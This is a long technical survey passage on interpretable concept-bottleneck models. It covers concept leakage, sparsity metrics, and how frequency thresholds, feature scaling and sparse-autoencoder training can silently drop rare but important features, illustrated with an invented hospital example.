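This score is positive when two extracted features carry more information about each other than the true features do. For example, an extractor might give higher soft values for tearing pain to patients who also have low blood pressure. Both scores are averages over features or pairs of features, and are close to zero for models that learn their features separately and use hard values.

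Correcting features by hand is a more direct test. Parisini and colleagues replace all of a model's feature values with the true ones and calculate

S = A(reference) − A(corrected)

where A(corrected) is the accuracy after the replacement and A(reference) is the accuracy of a predictor trained on true values from the start. If the model really uses the features as named, S should be about zero.

In one experiment, two models that differed only in λ had perfect accuracy on both the features and the final answer. Although their accuracy scores were identical, S was zero for the model with λ = 0.1 and 0.674 for the model with λ = 0.01, so correcting the second model's features reduced its accuracy from 100% to about 33%.

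A large S is clear evidence of leakage, but a small S doesn't rule it out. Concept embedding models can respond well to corrections despite severe leakage, partly because their training includes corrected values. For ordinary bottlenecks, the correlation between CTL and S ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight datasets. In the two datasets of real images, it was 0.72 for birds and 0.49 for skin lesions.

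All these tests need true feature values, which people have to supply when a language model wrote the features. CTL can also miss leakage if the extractor makes many mistakes, because the mistakes remove information about the answer and can offset what leakage adds.

The original causes of lost accuracy also increased leakage in most of the experiments' comparisons. Leakage was higher with an incomplete list in 14 of 15 comparisons, and with a predictor too simple for the task in seven of nine. Parisini and colleagues therefore advise designers to start by training several predictors on true feature values. If even a flexible predictor does poorly, the list is probably incomplete. The model will then lose accuracy if it uses hard values and tend to leak if it uses soft ones, and stronger supervision of the features often can't prevent this.

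### Why random words can predict well

A long list of soft features can leak information beyond what the features describe, even if nobody trains the extractor to help the predictor. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) tests this by replacing each GPT-3 description with one to five random English words. With 512 features, the random words identified birds as accurately as the descriptions did, but with 64, their accuracy fell sharply.

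The explanation is a matter of linear algebra. CLIP represents an image as a list z of n numbers and each phrase as another list of n numbers. If K phrases form the rows of a matrix T, the scores of the image on all the phrases are

s = Tz

up to a rescaling of the lists. If K is at least n and the phrases point in enough different directions, the predictor can recover z exactly from s. Any linear model that works on the image representation then has an equivalent that works on the scores, whatever the phrases mean. The weights would seem to say that a bird is a crow because it resembles certain words, but the words would only be a set of coordinates. De Santis and colleagues cite studies in which this effect appeared with roughly n/2 features.

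They also compared random words with real features in their own bottleneck. On birds, the real features were more accurate when about three to five of them accounted for each prediction. With ten or more, random words did about as well. Even at the strictest limits, random words scored far above chance, so a short list reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

Random questions should be a useful control for text too. A hospital could replace its 20 features with questions about unrelated words, keep everything else the same and retrain the predictor. With hard values, most answers would be "no" for nearly every note, and accuracy should fall close to chance. If it didn't, the answers would contain information unrelated to the questions.

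### Comparing methods at an equal number of features

Long lists of features gain accuracy from leakage, so a fair comparison has to hold the number of features constant. One measure of this number is the *number of effective concepts* (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class. Researchers fit each model with increasingly strong penalties on its weights until it reaches a chosen NEC, such as five, and then compare accuracies.

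De Santis and colleagues object that when there are few classes, NEC limits which features the model can use across all predictions. With a single yes/no outcome and an NEC of five, the model can use only five features for all patients, even if different patients are at risk for different reasons. They propose the *number of contributing concepts* (NCC) instead. A feature's contribution to a prediction is its value times its weight, ignoring the sign. NCC is the smallest number of features that together make up a chosen share of the total contribution, usually 95%, averaged over all predictions.

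If five features contribute 3.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 to the prediction for one note, the total is 4.4, and 95% of that is 4.18. The largest three add up to 4.2, so the count for this note is three. Another note could depend on three other features without raising the average count.

The choice between NCC and NEC matters for rare features. When feature values are either 0 or 1, an absent feature contributes nothing. Adding tearing pain to the hospital's list would therefore lengthen the explanation for only 30 of its 10,000 notes, and would hardly change the NCC. Under an NEC of five, tearing pain would have to replace a feature that applies to many more patients.

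### The pressure for short lists

Most of this evidence favours a short list. ClinStructor gained little from questions 21 to 40, and AnyBottle often reached nearly its full accuracy with a few dozen features. Long lists make random words look like good explanations. They are also harder to check, and Stammer and colleagues point out that a person can review a few dozen names but not thousands. In the MIT project, naming and labelling a feature cost about $0.16, or over $400 for the 2,648 features used for ImageNet.

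When a list of features has to be short, the usual rule is to keep the ones that improve the score most. LFD selects features by balanced accuracy, which equals AUC for a single yes/no feature. At the invented hospital, the medicines feature would therefore again score higher than tearing pain, and the hospital would keep the medicines feature if there were room for only one of them.

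## How frequency thresholds remove features

Many pipelines would drop tearing pain before anyone calculated its AUC because they apply a *frequency threshold*, a rule that keeps a feature only if it occurs in at least a set number or share of inputs. Other selection rules have no explicit frequency cutoff but still tend to remove rare features. These *implicit frequency filters* are harder to notice.

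### Minimum counts and minimum shares

The simplest threshold is a minimum count, such as four notes. A threshold can also be a minimum share, such as 1% of notes, which requires more notes as the dataset grows. Some programs drop near-constant columns, which are features with the same value for almost every input. At the invented hospital, the medicines feature passes all three rules, but tearing pain, which appears in 30 of 10,000 notes, passes only the minimum count.

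| Rule | Notes needed | Tearing pain |
|---|---|---|
| Present in at least four notes | 4 | Kept |
| Present in at least 0.05% of notes | 5 | Kept |
| Present in at least 0.5% of notes | 50 | Removed |
| Present in at least 1% of notes | 100 | Removed |
| Same value in no more than 99% of notes | 100 | Removed |

Dropping near-constant columns amounts to a frequency threshold for yes/no features, because a column with prevalence p has variance p(1 − p). The variance is 0.24 for the medicines feature and 0.003 for tearing pain. The rule also removes features that are almost always present.

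As data accumulates, a rare feature can pass a minimum count but still fall below a minimum share. If the hospital collected a million notes, about 3,000 would mention tearing pain, which is plenty for estimating the feature's weight. A minimum count of 100 would keep the feature, but a minimum share of 1% would still remove it.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* recommends dropping features that never vary in datasets with a few hundred texts and thousands of features, while noting that a feature can be constant in the sample but vary in the population. A random sample of 300 hospital notes has a 41% chance of containing no mention of tearing pain. Dropping that feature wouldn't change any result for those 300 patients, but a model built on them would have no feature for tearing pain when applied to the next patient.

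Some pipelines combine several rules. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) mapped the features that a language model uses when it processes a biology textbook. They required a minimum support rate (how often a feature is active) of 0.0005 and a minimum total activation of 10. They also removed the 20% of features with the lowest support in each layer. A percentage cut always removes something. If the hospital's list had 20 features, it would remove the four rarest, even if each occurred in hundreds of notes.

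Thresholds can also remove common features and keep rare ones. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) looked for specific text properties to vary in experiments. They dropped features active in more than 1% of the training data or more than 70% of the corpus, along with those that never varied. At the hospital, an upper limit of 1% would remove the medicines feature and keep the one for tearing pain.

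### Rare words in text classification

Frequency thresholds are much older than language models. Early text classifiers used individual words as features, which gave them far more features than their learning algorithms could handle. *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization*, a survey of the field, describes a common practice of removing every word that occurred in at most one, two or three training documents. The earliest example it cites is a 1961 paper by Maron.

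*A Comparative Study on Feature Selection in Text Categorization* (Yang and Pedersen, 1997) provides the best-known evidence for frequency thresholds. It compared five ways of choosing terms, including document frequency (the number of documents that contain a term) and two measures of how strongly a term is associated with a category, information gain and chi-square. On a collection of Reuters news stories, one classifier became more accurate after information gain was used to remove up to 98% of the terms. Document frequency performed similarly and was strongly correlated with the other two measures. Yang and Pedersen concluded that it could replace them when they would take too much computation.

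This seems to conflict with an older rule of thumb in text retrieval, that terms with low to medium frequency are the most informative. According to the survey, most words in a collection are extremely rare, so removing the nine in ten terms that appear in the fewest documents removes only those words and leaves the low-to-medium range untouched. Researchers also have to remove words such as "the" beforehand, or the most frequent terms will be useless.

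The method that did worst in Yang and Pedersen's comparison favours rare terms. Text-classification researchers call it mutual information, although it isn't the averaged quantity used earlier to measure leakage, which they call information gain. For a feature and a bad outcome, it is

log [ P(feature and bad outcome) / (P(feature) × P(bad outcome)) ]

The ratio inside the logarithm is 1.3 for the medicines feature and 12 for tearing pain, so the score ranks tearing pain higher. But a misspelling that occurs in a single note gets a ratio of 20 if that patient happened to have a bad outcome. Yang and Pedersen attribute the method's poor results to this bias toward rare features and to its sensitivity to errors in the estimated probabilities.

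Their result only weakly supports using frequency thresholds in a feature bottleneck. A news story about wheat contains many related words, so a classifier that loses one rare word can still use "grain" and "harvest". A named feature already covers its synonyms. The hospital's 30 notes include patients who said "ripping" or "tearing", and if the threshold removes that feature, no other column records the symptom.

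The length of the list matters too. *Frequency-based feature selection* (2008), a textbook section, notes that choosing the most frequent terms often works well when many thousands are kept. It also shows a case where this method does much worse than chi-square, and notes that it selects uninformative terms such as the days of the week. A bottleneck with 20 features has little room for such terms.

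### The rare item problem

Researchers searching shopping records for patterns ran into the same problem in the 1990s. They looked for *association rules*, such as "customers who buy cheese also buy beer". The *support* of this rule is the share of all purchases that contain both cheese and beer, and its *confidence* is the share of cheese purchases that also contain beer. A program reports only rules that reach a minimum support and a minimum confidence.

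In *Mining Association Rules with Multiple Minimum Supports* (1999), Liu, Hsu and Ma give the example of a food processor and a cooking pan. Few customers buy either, but each sale earns more profit than the sale of a loaf of bread. To find a rule that links them, a shop might have to lower the minimum support to 0.5%. The program would then also report that 0.5% of customers buy bread, cheese, milk and beer together, which is useless because nearly everyone buys those things. Liu and colleagues call this dilemma the *rare item problem*, a name they credit to Heikki Mannila.

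At the hospital, the rule "tearing pain, therefore bad outcome" has a confidence of 60% but a support of only 0.18%, or 18 notes in 10,000. The rule for the medicines feature has a confidence of 6.5% and a support of 2.6%. A minimum support of 1% removes the tearing-pain rule and every more detailed rule that includes tearing pain, since a combination can't be more common than its rarest part. Standard programs therefore save time by skipping all combinations that include an item already discarded as too rare.

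Lowering the minimum takes much more computation because common features combine in so many ways. Suppose the hospital has 20 unrelated features, each present in 40% of notes. All 21,699 combinations of up to five features then reach a support of 1%. At 0.1%, combinations of up to seven qualify, which raises the total to 137,979.

Liu and colleagues avoided this by giving each item its own minimum:

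minimum for item i = max(β × frequency of i, LS)

Here β is a fraction and LS is the lowest support the user will accept. A rule only has to reach the lowest minimum among its items. If the hospital chose β = 0.25 and LS = 0.1%, the tearing-pain rule would need a support of 0.1% and would pass. A combination of the 20 common features would need 10%, so only single features and pairs would qualify, reducing the number of combinations from 137,979 to 210. On a real dataset of 700 transactions, with β again at 0.25, the method kept 8.5% as many combinations as a single minimum of 1% did.

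The user still has to choose LS. At 0.2%, the tearing-pain rule would fall two notes short. The user can't find the right value from frequencies alone, because food processors matter for the profit on each one, which frequency doesn't measure.

### Why a threshold can be reasonable

Estimates for features found in only a few notes are unreliable. If a meaningless feature occurs in three notes, the chance that at least two of those patients had a bad outcome is about 0.7%. A sparse autoencoder can supply 10,000 candidate features, and if all were like this one, about 70 would look more dangerous than tearing pain by luck. Requiring each feature to occur in at least ten notes would remove them all.

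This argument doesn't justify removing the tearing pain feature itself. If a meaningless feature occurred in 30 notes, the chance that 18 or more of them had bad outcomes would be less than one in a trillion.

A related argument concerns overfitting, where a model learns accidents of its training data. The survey cites Fuhr and Buckley's suggestion that a text classifier may need 50 to 100 training examples per term. By that estimate, the hospital could use 100 to 200 features with its 10,000 notes. This is a reason to limit the number of features, but not to choose them by frequency.

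Extraction errors are a stronger reason to distrust rare features. If the extractor has 95% recall and 99% specificity, most of its flags are wrong for any feature with prevalence below about 1%. A 1% threshold would remove roughly those features, provided their true prevalence is known.

The program counts the extractor's flags, many of which can be false. The first pass flagged 128 notes for tearing pain, only 28 of them correctly. A minimum count of 50 would keep this feature. It would also keep a feature that no patient has, because a false-flag rate of 1% produces about 100 flags. After the second check removes most of the false flags, 37 remain for tearing pain, so the same threshold would remove the feature even though its flags are now more reliable.

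Rare features also take longer to check. To find 20 true cases in a random sample, a doctor would need to read about 50 notes for the medicines feature and about 6,700 for tearing pain. At two minutes a note, the first would take under two hours and the second more than 220. Checking only the flagged notes avoids most of this reading.

Another reason to filter features by frequency is readability. Winnicki and colleagues found that a single sentence can activate thousands of autoencoder features, many of which respond to punctuation, formatting or general turns of phrase. A map that included them all would be unreadable. They first filtered the features by frequency, then had a language model examine example sentences for each remaining feature and judge whether it belonged to biology, which is a more direct test of what a reader needs.

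Small groups also raise a privacy problem. If a published model shows that three patients had a certain rare job and that all three died, anyone who knows one of them learns that this person died in the hospital. A minimum group size helps prevent this. Publishing the tearing pain feature reveals less, because a reader who knows that a patient had it learns only that the patient's risk was 60%. The hospital could also use a rare feature internally and leave it out of the published version.

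These arguments mostly support a low minimum count, perhaps five or ten notes, rather than a minimum share of 1%. The argument about extraction noise is the exception, but measuring a feature's precision would address that noise better than counting the notes it flags.

### Adding up importance scores

A ranking can favour common features even without a frequency threshold. ClinStructor ranks its questions by the sum of the importance scores that the language model gave them across 1,000 notes. A question that the model proposes for only three notes can score at most 3, because the maximum importance is 1.0. It would rank below any question proposed for 11 notes with an importance of 0.3, and one proposed for 600 notes at that importance would score 180.

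Balanced sampling helps only partly. If the hospital used 500 notes from each outcome group, about 19 would mention tearing pain and about 457 would list five or more medicines. If the language model proposed each question only for notes with the feature, the tearing-pain question could score at most 19, while the medicines question would score 137 with an importance of only 0.3. The model might also propose the tearing-pain question for other patients with chest pain, which would raise its total, but it is less likely to propose it when the note doesn't mention tearing pain.

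Ranking by the average score instead would put the rare question first, with 1.0 against 0.3. It would also give the top score to any question the model proposed only once with an importance of 1.0, however odd. Summing the scores guards against this because questions that the model proposes repeatedly get higher totals.

The way ClinStructor groups questions can also hide a rare feature. The program merges questions that share a one-word name, then keeps the wording with the highest total score. If the name were "pain", a question about tearing chest pain could be merged with "Where is the patient's pain?", and the program would keep the more common wording. K and colleagues also tell the model to write general questions, such as asking for the patient's age rather than whether the patient is 60. Their extractor answers in free text, so the answer to a general question about pain could still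 include "tearing, in the chest", a detail that yes/no features would lose.

Other implicit filters include the kappa cut-off described earlier and any rule that selects features by how well they predict. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* does not select features this way, partly because doing so can remove features that have large effects but explain little of the overall variation.

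### How scaling changes an L1 penalty

Many designers let the predictor choose its own features by using an *L1 penalty*, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The fitting procedure maximises

ℓ(θ) − λ Σ |θⱼ|

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, θⱼ is the weight of feature j and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The intercept θ₀ has no penalty.

Suppose that all weights start at zero, so the model predicts the average risk of 5% for everyone. Giving one feature a tiny weight δ changes the log-likelihood by about

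δ × Σ xᵢ(yᵢ − 0.05)

where xᵢ is 1 if note i has the feature, and yᵢ is 1 if that patient had a bad outcome. The penalty costs λ|δ|. The feature can therefore enter an otherwise empty model only if λ is smaller than the absolute value of the sum.

For a yes/no feature, the sum is the number of bad outcomes among notes with the feature, minus the number expected at average risk. It is 260 − 200 = 60 for the medicines feature and 18 − 1.5 = 16.5 for tearing pain. With λ = 30, the model would include the medicines feature and leave out tearing pain, even though tearing pain multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by about 30.

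Designers often scale features first by dividing each column by its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), so that features with different ranges are comparable. This divides the sum by the same number:

- For the medicines feature, 60 / 0.490 is about 122.
- For tearing pain, 16.5 / 0.0547 is about 302.

With λ = 200, the scaled model would use tearing pain and ignore the medicines feature. The data and the type of penalty are unchanged, but the order has reversed. Software packages differ in whether they scale features by default, so a designer could choose whether to scale without realising it.

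Feldman and colleagues scaled their features, then ranked them by how much their average values differed between the two classes. They kept between 16 and 256 of the top features and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. At the hospital, the scaled difference would be 0.26 for the medicines feature and 0.64 for tearing pain, so tearing pain would rank higher.

Scaling also inflates the scores of features that coincide with bad outcomes by chance. A feature that occurs in only two notes, both about patients with bad outcomes, has a sum of 1.9 before scaling and 134 after, which is higher than the score of the medicines feature. Among 10,000 meaningless features that each occur in two notes, about 25 would occur only in notes about patients with bad outcomes. A low minimum count is therefore most useful when the next step scales the features.

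### Seven ways to rank the same two features

Designers also rank features by their average contribution to the predictions. Measured from the average patient, a feature's contribution to the log-odds is θ(x − p). Its absolute value is θ(1 − p) for a note with the feature and θp for a note without it, if θ is positive. Averaging over all notes gives

p × θ(1 − p) + (1 − p) × θp = 2θp(1 − p)

With the weights from the one-feature models, the average contribution of the medicines feature is 2 × 0.51 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.25. For tearing pain, it is 2 × 3.39 × 0.003 × 0.997, or about 0.02. A chart of average contributions would therefore show tearing pain as a minor feature.

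The other entries in the table also follow from the counts. For a single yes/no feature, AUC is (1 + recall − false-flag rate) / 2, where the false-flag rate is the share of patients without a bad outcome who have the feature. That is 3,740 of 9,500 for the medicines feature and 12 of 9,500 for tearing pain. The correlation with the outcome is

(P(feature and bad outcome) − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

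where q is the overall risk of 5%. For the medicines feature, the top of the fraction is 0.026 − 0.020. For tearing pain, it is 0.0018 − 0.00015, which is smaller, but the bottom is smaller still.

| Criterion | Five or more medicines | Tearing pain | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with the feature | 4,000 | 30 | Medicines |
| AUC of the feature alone | 0.563 | 0.517 | Medicines |
| L1 penalty at which it enters, unscaled | 60 | 16.5 | Medicines |
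| Mean absolute contribution to the log-odds | 0.25 | 0.02 | Medicines |
| Correlation with the outcome | 0.056 | 0.138 | Tearing pain |
| L1 penalty at which it enters, scaled | 122 | 302 | Tearing pain |
| Effect on the odds when present | × 1.7 | × 30 | Tearing pain |

The L1 entries are calculated as if each feature were the first to enter the model. After one feature enters, the penalty at which the other enters also depends on how many notes have both features.

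These rankings disagree because average contribution combines a feature's frequency, p, with the size of its effect when present, θ. Ranking by the average therefore partly ranks features by how common they are. This makes sense for a designer who wants to know which features account for most of the differences between predictions. But a doctor treating a patient with tearing pain needs to know what that finding means for this patient, and the other 9,970 notes have no bearing on how urgent it is.

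Even θ doesn't fully capture how important a feature is when it is present. The severe drug allergy from the earlier example doesn't raise the risk of a bad outcome, because staff always catch it. Its weight and its correlation with the outcome are therefore close to zero, and its AUC is about 0.5. No ranking based on these outcomes would select it, with or without scaling, so a doctor would have to tell the hospital that it matters.

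## Experiments on what frequency thresholds remove

The invented hospital example shows how a threshold can remove an important feature, but not how often this happens with real features. The most direct evidence comes from *DSAI* (Cho, Ka and colleagues, 2024), a method that uses GPT-4o to find features in text. The team raised a frequency threshold in steps and recorded which expert criteria the remaining features no longer covered.

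### A five-stage method

Cho and colleagues worked with advertising slogans and the titles of research papers, because experts have published advice on writing both. They used that advice to set nine criteria for slogans, such as avoiding misleading or exaggerated words, and twelve for titles. GPT-4o checked 3,000 texts against the criteria. The 600 texts that met the most criteria became the good group, and the 600 that met the fewest became the bad group.

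DSAI then looks for features that separate the two groups:

1. GPT-4o reads a few texts from each group and proposes "perspectives" for describing them, such as emotional tone. The prompt doesn't reveal the task. The team asked for 50 perspectives in each of three rounds and removed duplicates.
2. GPT-4o gives every text a value for every perspective. This stage accounts for most of the cost, about $2 for 100 short texts and ten perspectives.
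3. GPT-4o groups similar values within each perspective under a few labels.
4. The program calculates the share of good texts among those with each label. GPT-4o turns a label that is more common in good texts into a recommendation, and one that is more common in bad texts into something to avoid.
5. The program scores each feature by how well it separates the groups and drops those below a chosen score.

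The team also dropped features found in fewer than seven texts, which left 235 for slogans and 198 for titles.

### Swapping the labels

The first prompt hides the task because GPT-4o hardly used the examples when told what they were for. Cho and colleagues asked it what made a set of good texts high-quality, then asked the same about bad texts that they also called high-quality. The two lists of features overlapped by 89.5% for slogans and 94.1% for titles, though they should have been very different if GPT-4o had taken the features from the examples. A list that GPT-4o wrote without any examples overlapped with the first list by 100% for slogans and 95.6% for titles.

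The team also measured how many of the expert criteria each list covered.

| What GPT-4o saw | Slogan criteria covered | Title criteria covered |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Good texts | 66.7% | 54.2% |
| Good and bad texts | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Bad texts labelled as good | 94.4% | 45.8% |
| Good and bad texts with labels swapped | 77.8% | 83.3% |
| All five stages of DSAI | 100% | 83.3% |

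Some of these differences probably come from the length of the lists. GPT-4o wrote 100 slogan features without examples but only 18 from good examples, and a longer list has more chances to match each criterion. DSAI needed 235 features to cover all nine slogan criteria. Keeping only the 83 highest-scoring features reduced coverage to 88.9%, the same as the list written without examples.

A model whose list barely changes when someone swaps the labels is unlikely to notice a danger specific to one hospital.

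### How luck affects the score

The score in the last stage is the feature's *prominence*:

prominence = |2P(good | feature) − 1|

Here P(good | feature) is the share of good texts among the texts with the feature. A feature that is equally common in both groups scores 0, and a feature that occurs in only one group scores 1. The formula doesn't include frequency, so a rare feature can score highly.

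The formula works only if the two outcome groups are the same size. Across all the hospital's notes, 60% of those with tearing pain have a bad outcome, which gives a prominence of 0.2. A feature unrelated to the outcome would score 0.9, because only 5% of the notes with it would have a bad outcome. With 500 notes from each outcome group, tearing pain would score about 0.93 and the medicines feature about 0.14.

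A feature can also score high on prominence by coincidence. Suppose a meaningless feature occurs in seven slogans, the minimum DSAI allows, and each slogan is equally likely to come from either group.

| Good slogans among the seven | Probability | Prominence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 7 | 2/128 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 6 | 14/128 | 0.71 |
| 2 or 5 | 42/128 | 0.43 |
| 3 or 4 | 70/128 | 0.14 |

Weighting each prominence by its probability gives an expected score of 0.31. Among meaningless features of this kind, 45% would score above 0.348, the threshold that left DSAI with 83 slogan features. The expected score falls to 0.25 for a feature found in ten slogans and to 0.08 for one found in 93.

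Cho and colleagues report a mean prominence of 0.482 for slogan features found in ten texts or fewer, and 0.087 for those found in more than 500. They conclude that rare features separate the groups better. Chance alone would produce a mean of 0.25 to 0.31 for features in seven to ten texts, so it could explain a good part of the difference. The team checked a sample of 50 features by labelling texts again and recalculating how well each feature separated the groups. This check can reveal labelling errors but not coincidences, because the texts came from the same dataset.

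Even a fairly low minimum count removes most of these coincidences. If a meaningless feature had to occur in 20 slogans, its chance of scoring above 0.348 would be about 12%, and if it had to occur in 50, the chance would be below 2%.

### Raising the threshold

To measure what thresholds remove, one annotator loosely matched DSAI's features to the expert criteria, and three annotators settled the matches by majority vote. The team then removed features by frequency and, in a separate test, by prominence. These are the results for slogans:

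| Criteria covered (of 9) | Frequency threshold | Features left | Prominence threshold | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 236 | 0.003 | 235 |
| 8 | 93 | 86 | 0.348 | 83 |
| 7 | 217 | 66 | 0.549 | 44 |
| 6 | 571 | 38 | 0.714 | 15 |
| 5 | 661 | 31 | 0.750 | 12 |
| 4 | 1,005 | 16 | 0.833 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,115 | 9 | 0.857 | 5 |

A frequency threshold of 93 removed almost two thirds of the features but only one criterion. The choice of rule mattered more for shorter lists. The 15 most prominent features covered six criteria, while the 16 most frequent covered four.

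The rules also removed different criteria. The first two that the frequency threshold removed were avoiding misleading or exaggerated words, which the team had rated high in importance, and having a future-oriented tone, which it had rated moderate. The first two that the prominence threshold removed were including the brand name and positioning the brand clearly, both in the lowest importance group.

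DSAI initially covered ten of the twelve title criteria. Coverage fell to nine at a frequency threshold of 791 and to eight at 969. One of the two lost criteria was that a title should include the paper's main theme, which the team had rated critical. A preference for descriptive titles, from the lowest-rated group, remained the longest as the threshold rose.

The exaggeration criterion shows how much a feature's frequency depends on its wording. According to GPT-4o, 99% of the good slogans and 91% of the bad ones contained no exaggeration. "Contains no exaggeration" is therefore true of about 1,140 slogans, with a prominence of only 0.04. "Contains exaggeration" is true of about 60, with a prominence of 0.8. A frequency threshold of 93 would keep the first version and remove the second, although a logistic regression could use either equally well, because reversing a yes/no feature only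 reverses the sign of its weight and shifts the intercept.

Very high frequency thresholds leave features that can't separate the groups. If a feature occurs in n of the 1,200 slogans and n is more than 600, at most 600 of those n slogans are good, so its prominence is at most 1,200/n − 1. That limit is 0.2 for a feature in 1,000 slogans. One of DSAI's most frequent features, that a slogan should use a single language, was true of 1,196 slogans and had a prominence of 0.0033, the highest possible for that frequency.

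### Nine criteria are too few

These experiments are weak evidence about which features matter. With only nine criteria, losing one lowers coverage by 11 percentage points, and the researchers assigned the importance ratings themselves. They also didn't compare the thresholds with random deletion, which would also remove some criteria in cutting the list from 236 features to 86.

The comparison with prominence has a built-in bias. The good slogans are good because they met the expert criteria, so features that match the criteria tend to be more common in the good group and have high prominence. This need not hold at the hospital, where the severe drug allergy matters to doctors but is unrelated to the outcome, so its expected prominence is close to that of a meaningless feature.

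The thresholds that removed criteria were also unusually high. A threshold of 93 slogans is 7.8% of the collection, and 571 is 48%, while the seven texts that DSAI requires by default are 0.6%. The percentages for titles are unclear because some features have frequencies as high as 1,345, but the two groups contain only 1,200 titles.

Some of the published counts also conflict. The threshold results list 44 slogan features with a prominence of at least 0.549, but in a ranking of the same features, prominence has already fallen to 0.549 by the 20th.

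In a stronger test, specialists would rate the features before anyone counted how often each one occurs. Researchers would then compare selection rules that keep the same number of features, with random deletion as a baseline.

### Concepts too rare for their own unit

Sparse autoencoders provide evidence from far more features. They can miss rare properties even without a frequency threshold, because the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and a rare property contributes little to the total error.

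In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units, on the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet. They looked for units that stood for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 names in each category. Names common in the training text usually had a unit, and rare ones usually didn't.

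The frequency at which a name had an even chance of getting its own unit was slightly below

1 / (number of alive units)

where a unit is alive if it activates at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest autoencoder had about 12 million alive units, so a name needed to occur roughly once in 12 million tokens. The relationship was similar in all four categories. An autoencoder's size therefore sets an implicit frequency filter, and doubling the number of alive units would roughly halve the frequency a name needs.

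A model can hold information that has no unit of its own. Templeton and colleagues found units for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could name them all. Units can also identify something in combination, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" do for New York City. Combinations help less in a feature bottleneck, where a short list may include only one of the units needed.

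Some rare features may go missing because training stops too early. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small artificial network with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. When each feature was absent from 99% of the inputs, about 82% of the features still shared dimensions after 1,500 training steps, because the network had been trained on too few examples of each one. After 8,000 steps, none did. This was a toy network, not an autoencoder trained on real text, but the result is a reason to try longer training before concluding that a rare feature can't be learned.

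An example from bird photographs is less conclusive. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched groups of up to three autoencoder units to attributes that people had labelled. For "purple underparts", none of the four photographs that activated the matched units most strongly showed the attribute. The team attributes this to rarity, since very few birds in the collection have purple underparts. Purple may also be hard to tell from blue or black in a photograph, and one example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

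Later selection steps can remove a rare property that does get its own unit. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, extracted 4,285 units from CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. They kept the 397 that were associated with a higher risk of at least one later diagnosis at p ≤ 8.28 × 10⁻⁸, a strict cut-off that corrects for 604,185 tests. The same cut-off at the invented hospital would act as an implicit frequency filter:

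- A feature in 4,000 notes would need about 256 bad outcomes to pass, a risk of 6.4%.
- A feature in 30 notes would need 12, a risk of 40%.

Tearing pain would pass with its 18 bad outcomes. But a feature that raised the risk from 5% to 20% would almost certainly fail if it occurred in only 30 notes.

### Units that miss their own feature

A unit can also exist but respond to only some of the texts it should. Researchers call the share it responds to its *sensitivity*, which is similar to an extractor's recall. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests sensitivity in TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k highest-scoring units for each input, by paraphrasing texts and checking whether the same units stay active.

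| Autoencoder trained on GPT-2 | Rare units (active in 0.5–5% of inputs) | Common units (active in at least 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 units, k = 32 | 0.650 | 0.998 |
| 12,288 units, k = 128 | 0.585 | 0.956 |

In experiments that varied the two settings separately, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare units by 14.8 percentage points on average, while changing the number of units changed it by at most 1.9 points. With a larger k, the scores near the cut-off are closer together, so a small change in wording can push a unit below it. After paraphrasing, 94.1% of the active units closest to the cut-off became inactive, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

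Huang and colleagues then added a training penalty that applies when paraphrasing lets other units overtake an active one. This raised the sensitivity of rare units on new texts from 0.467 to 0.555. The gain was only 1.7 points with the Qwen language model, and there was none with Gemma.

Low sensitivity makes a rare feature look even rarer. If a unit for tearing pain responded to 58.5% of the hospital's 30 notes describing that symptom, it would be active in about 18. A minimum count of 20 would then remove the unit, even though enough patients have the symptom to meet that minimum.

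The earlier paper *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) seems to contradict the link with rarity, but it excluded the rarest units. Tian and colleagues had a language model write new texts similar to the ones that activated a unit, then tested whether the unit responded. The correlation between frequency and sensitivity was only −0.06. They included a unit only if they could find at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens and it still responded to shortened versions of them. These two conditions excluded 79% of the units they sampled from the widest autoencoder. Their autoencoder also had no fixed limit on active units per input, so it lacked the competition that Huang's team identified as the cause.

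Huang's study also didn't test the rarest units, because its averages leave out units active in less than 0.5% of inputs. A unit for tearing pain that is active in 0.3% of inputs would be left out.

Some evidence suggests that rare units often respond to something recognisable. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) divided 492 units into four groups by frequency. A model given only a unit's internal direction wrote up to eight texts meant to activate that unit, and succeeded for 98.6% of the most frequent group but only 62.4% of the rarest. A language model given 16 passages in which the unit was active succeeded for 84.5% of the rarest group. Collecting examples of a rare unit therefore seems to solve much of the problem, if enough examples exist.

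Another way to choose among rare units is to train the autoencoder several times and keep the units that reappear. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on 141 low-frequency units from a model that predicts protein structures. Nine of the 17 stable units passed a language model's test of interpretability, compared with eight of the other 124. Stability was a useful guide, but keeping only stable units would have discarded almost half of the interpretable ones. The result needs to be replicated, because the researchers chose this frequency range after an earlier sample showed no effect.

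### Rare subgroups in medical images

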